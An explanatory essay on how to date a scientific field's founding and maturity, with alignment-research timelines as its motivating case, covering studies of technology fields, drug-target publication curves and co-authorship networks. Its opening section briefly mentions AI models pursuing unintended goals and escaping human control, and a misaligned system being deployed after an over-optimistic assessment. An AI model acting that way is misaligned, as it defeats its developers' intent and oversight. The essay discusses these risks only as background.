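# How to date the founding and the maturity of a scientific field

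## What a field's maturation time is, and why alignment researchers estimate it

A scientific field's maturation time is the number of years between its founding and its maturity. Forecasters and funders use the maturation times of older fields to guess how long a young one will need. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, make such guesses too, because they want to know whether their methods will be ready before very capable AI systems arrive.

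Two dates fix the figure. The founding date is the year from which someone counts a field's age, under a stated rule, such as "the year of the first paper on the subject". The maturity point is the year in which the field first meets a stated criterion of maturity. The sum is then:

maturation time = maturity point − founding date

A field with a founding date of 1950 and a maturity point of 1980 took 30 years. That is one case, and one case says little about the next. To say how long fields usually take, a forecaster needs a reference class, meaning a set of past cases, and draws a base rate from it. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. Here it is a typical maturation time, usually the median. A second subtraction turns it into a forecast for a young field:

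years remaining = typical maturation time − present age

Subtracting a field's age from the median maturation time gives only a crude estimate of the time it has left. If five invented fields matured after 10, 15, 20, 40 and 60 years, their median is 20. For a sixth field that is 16 years old and not yet mature, subtraction gives 4 more years. But the sixth field has already taken longer than the two quickest, so only the three that took more than 16 years are still a guide. Their median is 40, which leaves 24 years. If the sixth field were still immature at 25, subtracting its age from the original median would give minus 5 years, which is meaningless.

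### Why the question comes up in alignment

Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data and feedback, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test what it does. The system can therefore end up pursuing something they never intended, a failure called misalignment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development can safely go, treats misalignment as a danger that rises with capability, because stronger models are more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape human control. Alignment researchers look for ways to train models towards the intended goals, examine their internal workings and test them.

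If the danger grows with capability, it matters a great deal whether those methods arrive in time. But according to the same paper, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The history of other fields is an obvious place to look for a rate of progress.

One estimate put forward among alignment researchers is based on scientific generations. The first leading thinkers in a new field have ideas striking enough to attract young researchers, who at first mostly add detail to those ideas. Serious criticism of the founders and any common ground between them come only with a younger generation, some 20 to 30 years later. Demanding new fields therefore need at least 30 to 40 years to reach normal science, Thomas Kuhn's term for research within a framework that its practitioners share. On this estimate, alignment is 10 to 15 years old and so has at least another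 25 to 35 years to go.

The subtraction is wrong. If the field is 10 to 15 years old and takes 30 to 40 years to mature, the remaining wait is between 15 years (30 − 15) and 30 years (40 − 10). A wait of 25 to 35 years would require a maturation time of 40 to 45 years. Perhaps the words "at least" are meant to cover the difference, but then the estimate no longer follows from the figure of 30 to 40 years.

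An arithmetic slip is easy to correct, but the 30 to 40 years are harder to evaluate because the estimate doesn't list the fields they come from. Readers therefore can't check the dates or see whether faster fields were left out. The criterion is also loose. The 30 to 40 years measure the time to normal science, with no test for when a field reaches it, while the 25 to 35 years measure the time to a modest degree of maturity and applicability. A field could reach these two points in quite different years, because engineers can have usable methods while theorists still disagree about the framework, and a field can agree on its framework long before it produces anything useful.

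The estimate was a reply to an argument about serial time, the part of a job that has to happen in sequence however many people are available. According to that argument, alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish in a quarter of the time, because each new person able to lead research tends to start a new line of research. If every line took 30 years of study, none would be finished until 30 years after the first leader began, however many leaders were added.

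The argument for serial time depends heavily on the assumption that all the directions take equally long. Suppose instead that their lengths vary at random, following an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years. Ten people working independently would then expect the first success after 3 years, the same as if their efforts added up. This model is too optimistic, because an exponential distribution allows a research programme to succeed almost immediately. If every direction needs at least 15 years, adding researchers can't reduce the wait below 15 years. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about a minimum time, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate that minimum.

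Someone who thinks that effort matters more than sequence will count person-years instead of calendar years. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, does this using rough estimates from AI models. It puts work on steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and all the rocketry up to and through the Apollo moon landings at about three and a half million. Its estimate for alignment so far is 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value near 10,000. The essay guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and concludes that it is not on track to finish in time. With the middle value, that guess implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, but the total depends heavily on the share already done, which is a personal judgement. Counting person-years also still requires a founding date, and the essay uses 2001, which makes alignment 25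 years old.

Extra years also might not help. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website of a book about the dangers of artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than people), argues that scientists usually reach the truth after believing something false and meeting evidence against it. With ASI, that evidence could be a disaster that kills everyone. The page concludes that people would probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong theory with three hundred years and no retries.

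*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a less drastic version of the worry. At any given moment, researchers might be unable to tell whether alignment research is mostly right or mostly wrong. An over-optimistic safety assessment could then lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

The years steam engineers took to make boilers safe include the years they spent learning from explosions. Using a maturation time from such a field as a base rate for alignment assumes that alignment researchers can learn from failures in the same way. To some extent they can, since they test their methods on present models, but how far the lessons carry over to much stronger models is disputed.

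### Rules of thumb and a study with stated dates

Figures without a stated sample are common outside alignment too. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software often takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology needs over 50 years of deployment at scale to reshape the economy. He supports these figures with examples, including neural networks, the Linux operating system and self-driving cars, but does not explain how he chose them. By his figures, maturation time depends heavily on what "mature" means. A technology can reach a solid laboratory demonstration within 15 years and still be half a century away from reshaping the economy.

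Brooks's account of neural networks also shows how the choice of founding date changes a field's maturation time. He says neural networks took sixty years of research to reach today's large language models. That fits a count from 1960, when, by his account, one type of artificial neuron became standard. But he dates the first computational model of a neuron to 1943, and counting from then gives nearly eighty years.

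Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment were more explicit. Around 2021 they studied how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, and they published their fields, their dates and their definitions, so a reader can take their figure apart. The ten fields were:

- artificial intelligence
- fusion power
- quantum computing
- RNA vaccines
- solid-state batteries
- clean meat, which is meat grown from cells
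- DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA
- genetic circuits, which are engineered networks of genes
- atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble objects atom by atom
- Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme to repair the damage of ageing

Snodin and Kinniment chose these fields to resemble the emerging ones that people might care about today, with a clear technological goal, a recognisable end-point and a substantial role for academic research. They favoured recent fields and large ones, partly because large fields leave more records. They included fields they already knew of or could find by searching and asking people in their networks. They also drafted a history of reusable spaceflight but left it out of the study.

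They spent 10 to 20 hours researching most fields, and 5 or 6 hours on each of the two they already knew well. They relied mainly on Wikipedia and web searches, which often led them to skim papers or books. They wrote a timeline for each field and gave it two dates. They also recorded year by year whether each of 29 conditions held, for instance whether an early prototype existed, to see which conditions tended to come before a field's breakthrough.

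Their founding date is the "origin year", the year someone first deliberately explored the technology rather than just having the idea for it. For clean meat they chose a year around the 1950s because they believe Willem van Eelen began working on it then. For DNA nanotechnology they chose 1982, when Ned Seeman published what the field later regarded as its founding paper.

Their maturity point is the "establishment year", the year in which a field first became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract funds and experts without depending on a few people or funders. In practice they looked for an expectation of steady money from varied sources, many research groups regularly applying for it, and a clear identity, with researchers who shared goals and basic knowledge and agreed on the main problems. Quantum computing did not meet these criteria in 1993, when there was only a little theoretical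 work, supported by general physics funding. Shor's algorithm, a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used codes, appeared in 1994. The field met the criteria by 1996, when the US government was organising workshops and asking for research proposals.

Snodin and Kinniment explain their date for each field in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*. The date for fusion was less clear-cut than some others and is openly a compromise. Kinniment chose 1955, when several countries admitted to having fusion programmes, partly because it was about halfway between the false reports of success in 1951 and the declassification of the research in 1958. Snodin judged two of the fields and Kinniment the other eight, so each date is one person's reading of a fairly quick search and could easily be off by a few years.

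Eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining, with a median of 18 years from origin year to establishment year. Their times ranged from 5 to 63 years, and the other two fields had still not become self-sustaining after more than thirty. Snodin warns that the result is probably very sensitive to the choice of fields, that big technologies may mature more slowly than most fields, and that the numbers are not forecasts for a typical field. He would begin any statement of the findings with "for these 10 technology fields".

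A field can pass this test before it has produced anything dependable. Kinniment dates the establishment of artificial intelligence to 1956, when researchers met at the Dartmouth workshop and agreed on the subject's foundations and aims. The field then had a community and a future, but no dependable products for people who needed them.

If alignment takes 18 years to mature and its present age is again taken as 10 to 15 years, it has 3 to 8 years left. The rule of thumb about scientific generations gave 15 to 30 years after the field's age was correctly subtracted. Neither estimate means much unless the reader knows how its author made three choices.

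Estimates of a field's maturation time depend on the chosen start date. If Snodin and Kinniment had counted from the first idea instead of the first deliberate work, and the idea had come ten years earlier in every field, their median would have been 28 years instead of 18, even if everything afterwards had happened at the same time. Estimates also depend on what counts as maturity, since secure funding, a shared framework and methods that work can arrive decades apart. The choice of sample matters too, because the 18-year median covers only the eight fields that had matured, and any fair way of counting the two that had not would make the typical time longer.

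## Choosing the founding date

Fields rarely begin on a particular day. Someone has an idea, someone else tries it out years later, and a community may form only decades after that. Six kinds of event could each supply a founding date, and they usually happen in roughly this order:

- someone states the idea
- someone starts to work on it deliberately
- a first result appears
- the field gets a name
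- a meeting or a journal brings its researchers together
- steady funding arrives

These events follow only a rough order. In all eight of Snodin and Kinniment's self-sustaining fields, the first prototypes appeared after deliberate work began and no later than the establishment year. In seven of the eight, a network of researchers also formed in that period. But Snodin found that funders sometimes came before the prototypes and sometimes after.

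### What speaks for and against each event

Dating a field from the idea behind it suits someone who wants to know how long a good idea takes to become useful, because the count includes the years when nobody acted on it. But ideas seldom have a clear beginning. People who study how societies think about the future can trace their subject to the Oracle of Delphi or to H. G. Wells, more than two thousand years apart. An idea can also go unused for decades, and counting those years doesn't help measure how long the work takes once somebody starts it.

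Counting from the first deliberate work avoids the idle years. Snodin and Kinniment chose this event for their origin year, and it comes closest to what a forecaster usually wants to measure, which is how long people had to try before they succeeded. But the first person to work on something often works alone, publishes little and leaves few records, so a historian with a day or two for each field can easily miss them.

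A first result is easier to find because researchers tend to publish results with a date, but using it as the founding date leaves out the failed attempts that came before. It leaves out more in fields where the early work was harder. Interest in solid-state batteries began in the 1960s, and the attempts of the next two decades produced nothing viable. Developers made the first fully solid lithium batteries in 1992, which Kinniment takes as the year the field became self-sustaining. If the first working battery also marked the field's founding, its maturation time would be zero.

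A field's name shows that researchers had begun to see themselves as doing the same thing, and anyone can search for it. But names come late and change. Meat grown from cells has been called "in-vitro meat", "cultured meat" and "clean meat". Someone who searches only for the newest name will date the field later than someone who searches for all three. When Snodin and Kinniment tried counting papers, their search terms probably missed early work from before a field had settled on its vocabulary. The same problem affects any founding date based on publication counts.

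Meetings and journals have exact dates, and a list of participants shows who belonged to the field. But some communities form through letters and visits, without formal meetings or journals. Snodin and Kinniment allowed for this by counting a field as founded once very roughly five interested researchers were in fairly regular contact. This looser threshold is useful because it works for informal groups as well as for conferences.

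Steady funding marks the point at which effort becomes substantial. Snodin and Kinniment set the threshold at a million dollars a year in 1990 prices, from funders who accepted a real chance of failure. But funding records are hard to get, and a founding date based on them ignores earlier work done with little money. Funding is also closely related to the study's endpoint, since a self-sustaining field is by definition one that can attract funds. Still, in some of the eight fields studied, more than ten years passed between the first funding of this kind and the year the field became self-sustaining.

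### Whether a founding has a true date

Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to doubt that one of these events must be the real beginning and that better historical research would identify it. He did so in "Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery", a 1962 article in *Science*, and used the same material in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the book in which he described normal science. He was writing about discoveries rather than fields, and his main example was oxygen.

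In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red oxide of mercury, collected the gas it gave off, and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775, after more tests, he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed escaped from things as they burned. In Paris, Antoine Lavoisier at first thought the gas was a purer form of common air, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the main constituents of the atmosphere.

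Priestley collected oxygen in 1774, but he didn't know what it was. If collecting the gas counts as discovering it, then anyone who had ever bottled impure oxygen also discovered it. We could require the discoverer to have understood the gas, but it isn't clear how well, because Lavoisier's own theory of it contained serious mistakes. Kuhn argued that discovering something means finding both that it exists and what it is, which takes time. According to *Scientific Discovery*, a philosophical paper on Kuhn's argument, his view allows historians to say only that oxygen was discovered some time between 1774 and 1777.

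Kuhn thought that only some discoveries could be dated to a single moment. When chemists looked for elements missing from the periodic table, they knew in advance what they expected to find, so they could see an element and recognise it at the same time. Such a discovery can be given a precise date.

The founding of a field is usually more like the discovery of oxygen, in that early workers can't tell what their work will turn into and nobody has an earlier description to check it against. Ned Seeman's 1982 paper on DNA lattices, for instance, counted as a founding paper only in hindsight. The range of possible dates is also much wider for fields, at more than fifty years for clean meat compared with three for oxygen.

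But dating a field differs from dating the discovery of oxygen in a way that helps the forecaster. The date of oxygen's discovery is vague because understanding comes by degrees, and no definition of "enough understanding" seems better than the next. The candidate events for a field's founding are mostly separate events with their own dates. People agree that the Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956 but disagree about what to count it as, and a stated rule can settle that disagreement. Kuhn's argument therefore undermines any claim to have found a field's true founding date, but not the practice of choosing one type of event and using it consistently. Where the chosen event is drawn out, as the start of one person's research often is, a range of years is more accurate than a single year.

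### The Dartmouth workshop as a beginning and as an end

The Dartmouth workshop is an attractive starting point for the history of artificial intelligence. Its 1955 proposal gave the field its name, and the meeting brought many of the field's researchers together for the first time. Some forecasters start there, including Tom Davidson in his forecast of when AI will match human abilities.

Snodin and Kinniment use the same workshop to mark AI's maturity rather than its founding. By their account, work on thinking machines was already well under way before the workshop. Research in the 1940s had shown similarities between neurons and digital systems, wartime codebreaking had raised hopes for computers, and the US government was investing heavily in machine translation. Small groups of researchers had also grown and made some contact with one another.

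The eight maturation times in the study were 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. The 5-year figure is for genetic circuits, so AI must have taken at least 16 years to reach maturity in 1956, and the study's founding date for AI can be no later than 1940. By the study's dating, AI is at least 86 years old in 2026, compared with 70 if counted from Dartmouth.

Both uses of 1956 are reasonable. Davidson wants to know how long an organised field has been trying to build AI, while Snodin and Kinniment want to know how long the field took to become organised. Combining the two would be a mistake. A forecaster who took 1956 as the founding date and added the study's median of 18 years would conclude that AI became self-sustaining in 1974, 18 years after the date the study used for AI when calculating that median.

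Their record of AI stops in 1974 because they followed it only as far as the first "AI winter", a period when funding and confidence fell. Snodin concedes that AI may have stopped being self-sustaining at some point between 1960 and 2000. So the meeting that some people treat as the start of AI, and others as the end of its early struggles, may not have made the field permanently self-sustaining.

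### Clean meat and genetic circuits

A reader of the study suspected that much of the gap between its figures for clean meat (63 years) and genetic circuits (5 years) came from the choice of starting dates. The study seemed to count clean meat from roughly when someone first proposed it, but genetic circuits from a later event, perhaps the start of the work itself.

Snodin replied that he and Kinniment had applied the same rule to clean meat and genetic circuits. They had dated clean meat from Willem van Eelen's work, not from a proposal, and as far as they knew, nobody worked on genetic circuits until much later.

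This answers the objection that they used two definitions, but it doesn't show that they applied a single definition equally well. Snodin was unsure whether the project's notes recorded van Eelen's work in the 1950s, and the late founding date for genetic circuits depends on their not having found anyone earlier. A short search can find a known pioneer more reliably than it can rule out unknown ones.

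Defining a field more narrowly also tends to make its founding date later, even when the rule for dating it stays the same. Research on genetic circuits grew out of advances in the 1970s and 1980s in handling DNA and understanding how the parts of a cell work. A biologist studying how genes switch one another on in 1980 was working on genetic circuits only if the term includes natural circuits as well as those people design. Under that broader definition, the field was at least twenty years old by 2000.

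The study's dates allow a rough comparison under other rules. Snodin and Kinniment judged that clean meat became self-sustaining in 2013, when the public saw a prototype burger, and that genetic circuits did in 2000, when two papers in *Nature* described the first working synthetic circuits.

| Founding event | Clean meat | Years to 2013 | Genetic circuits | Years to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deliberate work | about 1950 | 63 | 1995 | 5 |
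| Early US government support | 1970s (NASA) | 34 to 43 | 1997 (DARPA, a defence research agency) | 3 |
| A publication that drew wide attention | 2005 | 8 | 2000 | 0 |

Clean meat is slower in every row, so the reader's suspicion doesn't change the ranking. But the gap between the two fields shrinks from 58 years to 8, and a later date for clean meat would also lower the average for the whole sample. The zero in the last row repeats the Dartmouth problem, because the *Nature* papers can't be both the start of the field and the evidence that it had matured.

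### How far back to look

A historian searching for the first deliberate work in a field has to decide how far back to look, because a 20-year search will miss the start of a field that took 30 years to develop. Two American studies from the 1960s show how much this choice matters. Both looked for the origins of new technologies, but they covered different periods and reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic research.

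The Department of Defense began Project Hindsight in 1965 to find out what its research spending had bought. Teams of engineers and scientists compared each of twenty recent military systems, among them the Polaris missile, the C-141 transport aircraft and two naval mines, with an older system that did a similar job. They looked for science and technology that the older system lacked, then traced each advance back to "events", each defined as a new idea together with the work that tested it. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, gives a total of 710 events. Each team had about three months and counted only contributions made since the Second World War, effectively a window of about 20 years.

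Within that window, Chalmers Sherwin, who oversaw the project, put the share of events that were basic research done purely for knowledge at 0.3 percent, while nearly 95 percent had a recognised defence need behind them. In their 1967 article *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson attributed the improvement in each system to the combined effect of many innovations. Most of these were recent, since only 10 percent existed when engineers designed the older system.

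This was unwelcome news for the National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of basic research. It commissioned a study of its own from the Illinois Institute of Technology, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers chose five civilian innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, a group of materials used in early computer memories
- the video tape recorder
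- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas in order to study them

They set no 20-year limit, and some of their events go back to the 1850s. They sorted the events into non-mission research (done for knowledge, without regard to its use), mission-oriented research (done with a particular application in mind), and development. About 70 percent of the events were non-mission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The table shows the share of each type of research that was complete at three points before the innovation.

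| Years before the innovation | Non-mission research | Mission-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

A 20-year window would have missed 70 percent of the non-mission research in the TRACES sample, but only 38 percent of the mission-oriented research. Because a short window leaves out a larger share of the basic research, it makes a technology look both younger and more practical in its origins than it was.

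The people who ran Hindsight knew that its time frame limited what it could show. Sherwin wrote that the results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. The final report acknowledges that the project does not support valid conclusions about the long-term value of such research, because many of the important events fell outside the years it covered.

There is still a case for the 20-year window. In the Hindsight data, events become rarer the further back one looks beyond about five years before a system's development, and there are few near the far edge of the window. This suggests that a longer search would have added little, since one might expect many events near that edge if much of the important work had been older.

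That inference is weaker than it looks. In the TRACES sample, 40 percent of the non-mission events happened between 30 and 20 years before the innovation, and only 15 percent in the decade after that. Someone who looked at only the last 20 years would find little basic research and miss the larger amount done just before then. The Hindsight teams also relied on memories and files, and people forget old contributions and lose files.

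A better defence is that Hindsight examined upgrades, such as the step from the first Minuteman missile to the second, whereas TRACES examined new kinds of product. Engineers improving a missile can take the underlying science for granted. A 50-year search from the 1960s would have reached the early days of aircraft and engine design, and might well have shown a larger role for basic science. But a 50-year search from 2014 would reach back only to 1964, and could again find mostly engineering. On this view, 20 years is long enough to explain the improvement of a mature technology.

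How the teams classified events may also explain some of the disagreement. Each TRACES team sorted its own events with a good deal of freedom, and each study's findings favored the kind of research its sponsor funded.

The distinction between upgrades and new products is the most useful part of the dispute for choosing a founding date. A founding date marks the start of something new, so TRACES is the closer model and a 20-year search is too short. In Snodin and Kinniment's fields, people also began doing theoretical work out of interest in the subject about 25 years or more before the fields became self-sustaining, so a 20-year search would have missed the beginning of that work.

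Looking further back creates its own problem, because a longer search always finds earlier contributions. The TRACES history of magnetic ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, more than fifty years before the first commercial use in the early 1950s. The chemists of 1895 contributed to computer memory, but they weren't trying to build it. If every contribution counted as a beginning, the founding date would depend mainly on how far back the historian searched.

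The search for a founding event should be wide, but it should accept only an event that fits the rule. It should also cover the same number of years for every field. Snodin and Kinniment began most of their records in 1920, which gives clean meat 93 years of history before it became self-sustaining. A record beginning in 1920 would give AI and fusion only about 35. It would therefore be long enough to include a pioneer who started 60 years before the field became self-sustaining in clean meat, but not in AI or fusion.

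### A rule that works for every field

A forecaster could date each field from the first documented work whose stated aim was the field's goal. The document might be a paper, a patent, a grant proposal or a dated notebook. This rule is close to Snodin and Kinniment's origin year, except that it requires a record from the time. Van Eelen's work could still date clean meat to the 1950s, but only if somebody produced evidence of it from that decade.

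The founding event has to be recognisable at the time, to someone who doesn't know whether the field will succeed. Seeman's 1982 paper qualifies because a reader that year could see that he was proposing to build structures out of DNA. "The paper that launched the field" is not a usable rule, because failed fields have no such paper. Without a founding date, they would drop out of the sample, which would make success look quicker and more common than it is.

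The founding event should not be part of the test for maturity. For Snodin and Kinniment, maturity partly means having a community with shared aims, so under their definition a meeting that creates such a community can't also mark the field's founding.

Two people should date each field separately and then compare their dates. The Hindsight staff tried something similar when they had two teams study the same torpedo, the Mark 46. One team investigated almost 40 percent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 percent of the other team's events. Snodin and Kinniment had one person date each field, so they had no similar check on how much the founding dates depend on who chose them.

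Finally, the forecaster should report a second founding date for each field, again using one type of event for all of them. The year when about five researchers were first in regular contact would be a good choice, because it doesn't depend on a lone pioneer. If both dates give a maturation time of around 20 years, the choice between them hardly matters. If one gives 60 years and the other 10, the forecaster should repeat the whole calculation with each set of dates and publish both results.

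## Dating a field from its publication record

Two careful historians can apply the same rule and still choose different years. Some researchers therefore calculate dates from databases of papers, so that anyone with the same database and search terms can repeat the work. Some fit a curve to the growing number of papers on a topic. Others track who writes papers together and look for when scattered groups join into one community.

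### Fitting a growth curve

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, used a growth curve called the TIME model (short for Technology Innovation Maturation Evaluation) to study how long biomedical research takes to produce drugs. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose a topic, usually the molecule in the body that a drug acts on, and wrote search terms for it.
2. They counted the matching papers for each year in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They started from the first year of unbroken publication and dropped any earlier papers that came before a gap.
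3. They added up the yearly counts to get the cumulative number of papers, N.
4. They fitted a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, to the logarithm of N.
5. They called the date at which the fitted curve speeds up most the initiation point, and the date at which it slows down most the established point.

The curve has this form:

log N = log L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the year, L is the number of papers the topic will eventually approach, t₀ is the midpoint of the S, and k is the growth rate, which sets how steep the S is.

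The time between the two points follows from the formula. Let s be the share of its final height that the curve has reached, so that s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x = k(t − t₀). The slope of s is s(1 − s). The second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope is changing, is s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). It reaches its highest and lowest values where 6s² − 6s + 1 = 0, which gives s ≈ 0.21 and s ≈ 0.79. At those heights x is −1.317 and +1.317. In years:

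initiation point = t₀ − 1.317/k

established point = t₀ + 1.317/k

interval = 2.63/k

The interval therefore depends only on how steep the curve is. If k is 0.1, the interval is 26 years, and if k is 0.5, it is about 5 years. The calculation does not take into account what the papers report, so a topic whose researchers found a cure would get the same dates as one whose researchers refuted one another, if their papers accumulated at the same pace.

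Because the model uses logarithms, both points also come earlier in a topic's life than their names suggest. For a topic that will eventually produce 10,000 papers, the initiation point falls at about the 7th paper and the established point at about the 1,430th, when six-sevenths of the papers are still to come. If the two points are 25 years apart, the yearly number of papers keeps rising for almost nine years after the established point, even though the percentage growth of the total has slowed.

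### From research on a target to an approved drug

McNamee and colleagues applied the model to the 138 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2010 to 2014. They couldn't identify a clear target for 17 of the drugs, and the papers on the targets of another 19 did not follow the curve. For the remaining 102, the median initiation point was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, 29 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to approval.

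Some initiation points match recognisable events. Two of the drugs act on a protein of the hepatitis C virus, and their initiation point is 1986, between a 1985 report on purifying the virus and the cloning of its genome in 1989. The initiation point for a cystic fibrosis drug is 1976, which corresponds to early studies of how the disease is inherited, about a decade before researchers discovered the protein the drug acts on.

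Early starts like this are common in the study. Eder and colleagues had previously dated new kinds of drug from key papers, such as the first description of a target, and found a median of 22 years to approval. For drugs that appeared in both studies, McNamee and colleagues' initiation points were on average 12 years earlier than Eder's. Starting from the curve instead of a key paper therefore makes the typical wait about 50% longer, even though the drugs reached patients at the same time.

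The 36 years also don't measure how long a topic takes to produce its first drug, because 49 of the 102 drugs were follow-on products, which came after another drug of the same kind. The median initiation point was 1968 for these and 1978 for the 53 that were first in their class. Counting to 2012, the middle of the approval period, gives about 44 years for the follow-on drugs and 34 for the first-in-class drugs.

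Some evidence links the established point to usefulness. None of the 102 drugs won approval before its target reached that point. Drugs that entered trials after that point took an average of 8.5 years to win approval, while those that entered earlier took 11.5 years. McNamee and colleagues suggest that publication slows when researchers have answered most of the open questions, so drug developers are no longer working without those answers.

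But part of the three-year difference may come from the way the groups were formed. Every drug in the slower group began its trials before the established point and won approval after it, and long trials are more likely than short ones to span any given date. If half of all trials lasted 6 years and half lasted 12, the average would be 9 years, but trials that spanned a randomly chosen date would average 10.

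The sample also contains only approved drugs, which exposes it to survivorship bias. A target that researchers had studied for 40 years without producing a drug could not appear in it. McNamee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many drugs failed because the research behind them was immature.

McNamee and Ledley (2017), in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, found that cancer drugs designed around a known target or made from biological molecules won approval an average of 44 years after the initiation point. By contrast, about two-thirds of the cancer drugs that researchers had found by screening compounds for a useful effect, often without knowing how they worked, won approval before the established point. A field can therefore produce something useful while its literature is still growing rapidly, provided users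 don't need the theory.

Three of the sixteen research areas in the cancer study, including synthetic biology, were still growing exponentially, so they had no established point, and the model could not predict when they would reach one. Forecasters would have the same problem with alignment if its literature is still growing exponentially.

### Judgement in the choice of curve

Historians' opinions still affect the dates. McNamee and colleagues tried several curves, and a variant of the Gompertz curve fitted the data slightly better than the logistic, with an average error of 199 against 226. They kept the logistic because its initiation points more often matched the advances that experts single out in review articles, while the Gompertz variant often put the start after a long period of rapid progress. That is a sensible reason, but it means that the model's agreement with historians is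 not independent evidence for it.

Some fields don't follow an S-curve. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) models the spread of ideas as if they were diseases, with an apprenticeship between meeting an idea and publishing on it. In one of its six fields, cosmological inflation (the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast), the number of authors grew almost in a straight line. The number working on cosmic strings, part of a rival explanation for the structure of the universe, followed the S-curve closely.

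Fewer new authors were taking up cosmic strings, and Bettencourt and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that measurements of the early universe had come to favour inflation. Anyone who took the slowdown as a sign of maturity would have mistaken a theory that was losing support for one that had settled its main questions.

Ackermann (2006) describes more extreme cases, in which an exciting report attracts many scientists, who publish many papers and then lose interest when nobody can confirm the discovery. Two examples are polywater, a supposed new form of water, and cold fusion, supposed nuclear fusion at around room temperature. A cumulative count of papers that rises steeply and then levels off also forms an S-curve, so the TIME model could assign a failed field a very short maturation time.

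### When separate groups of authors join up

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, studied how researchers collaborate as well as how much they publish. They collected each field's papers through keyword and citation searches and had experts check the results. They drew a network with a point for each author and a link between any two who had written a paper in the field together. Two authors belong to the same connected group if a chain of co-authors runs between them. If A wrote a paper with B, and B wrote another with C, then A and C are in the same group.

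A young field usually consists of small, unconnected teams. As collaboration increases, some teams begin to share members. Once the average author has enough collaborators, the groups merge rapidly until one contains most of the field. Bettencourt and Kaiser date the field's formation to this transition. They reason that people from different teams can work together widely only when they share questions, concepts and methods.

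They measured the increase in collaboration with a simple formula:

links = A × (authors)^α

A is a constant for each field. If α is 1, the average number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If α is 1.38, as it was for cosmological inflation, each doubling of the number of authors raises the average by 30 percent.

The 2008 study covered eight fields, including cold fusion. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), Bettencourt and Kaiser dropped cold fusion and added nanotechnology and sustainability science. The table combines the results.

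| Field | α | Authors when the transition began | Authors by the end of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 1.05 | 18 | 66,629 |
| Scrapie and prions (infectious proteins) | 1.12 | 61 | 14,620 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 114 | 3,410 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 157 | 4,190 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 | 7,518 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 228 | 2,292 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 915 | 25,022 |
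| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 | 333,990 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 | 36,984 |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | none | 1,637 |

Cold fusion had 871 papers, but its authors stayed in small, separate groups. Size doesn't explain this, since inflation began its transition with 114 authors and cold fusion had 14 times as many. The network method therefore identified a failed field that could have looked mature on a growth curve. One case can't show how often the method would identify other failed fields.

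Passing the test also does not prove that a field is sound. Research on cosmic strings, for example, passed it. Bettencourt and Kaiser note that very large networks, such as the network of all inventors on US patents, can go through a similar transition without being a single field. They conclude that the transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

For quantum computing, the date from the network is close to 1996, the year Snodin and Kinniment give for the field's establishment. The database starts in 1967, but links per author did not increase until about 1994–95, when new quantum algorithms appeared. A forecaster who used that increase as the founding date would therefore leave out decades of earlier work.

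To assign a year to the transition, a forecaster also has to decide how large the largest group must be. The 2015 paper tracks fields by their number of authors rather than by year, and the sizes in the table mark when the largest group starts to take over. According to the paper's fitted formula, that group would then contain roughly 11 percent of authors in quantum computing and 2 percent in sustainability science. A forecaster who waited until it contained more than half would choose a later year.

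The method may also work poorly for older fields. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that the transition happens partly because young researchers move between institutions after their doctorates and write papers with new colleagues at each. That career stage became standard only in the second half of the twentieth century. In an earlier field, or one where companies did most of the work and published little, joint papers might never link the authors into one network, however well they understood their subject.

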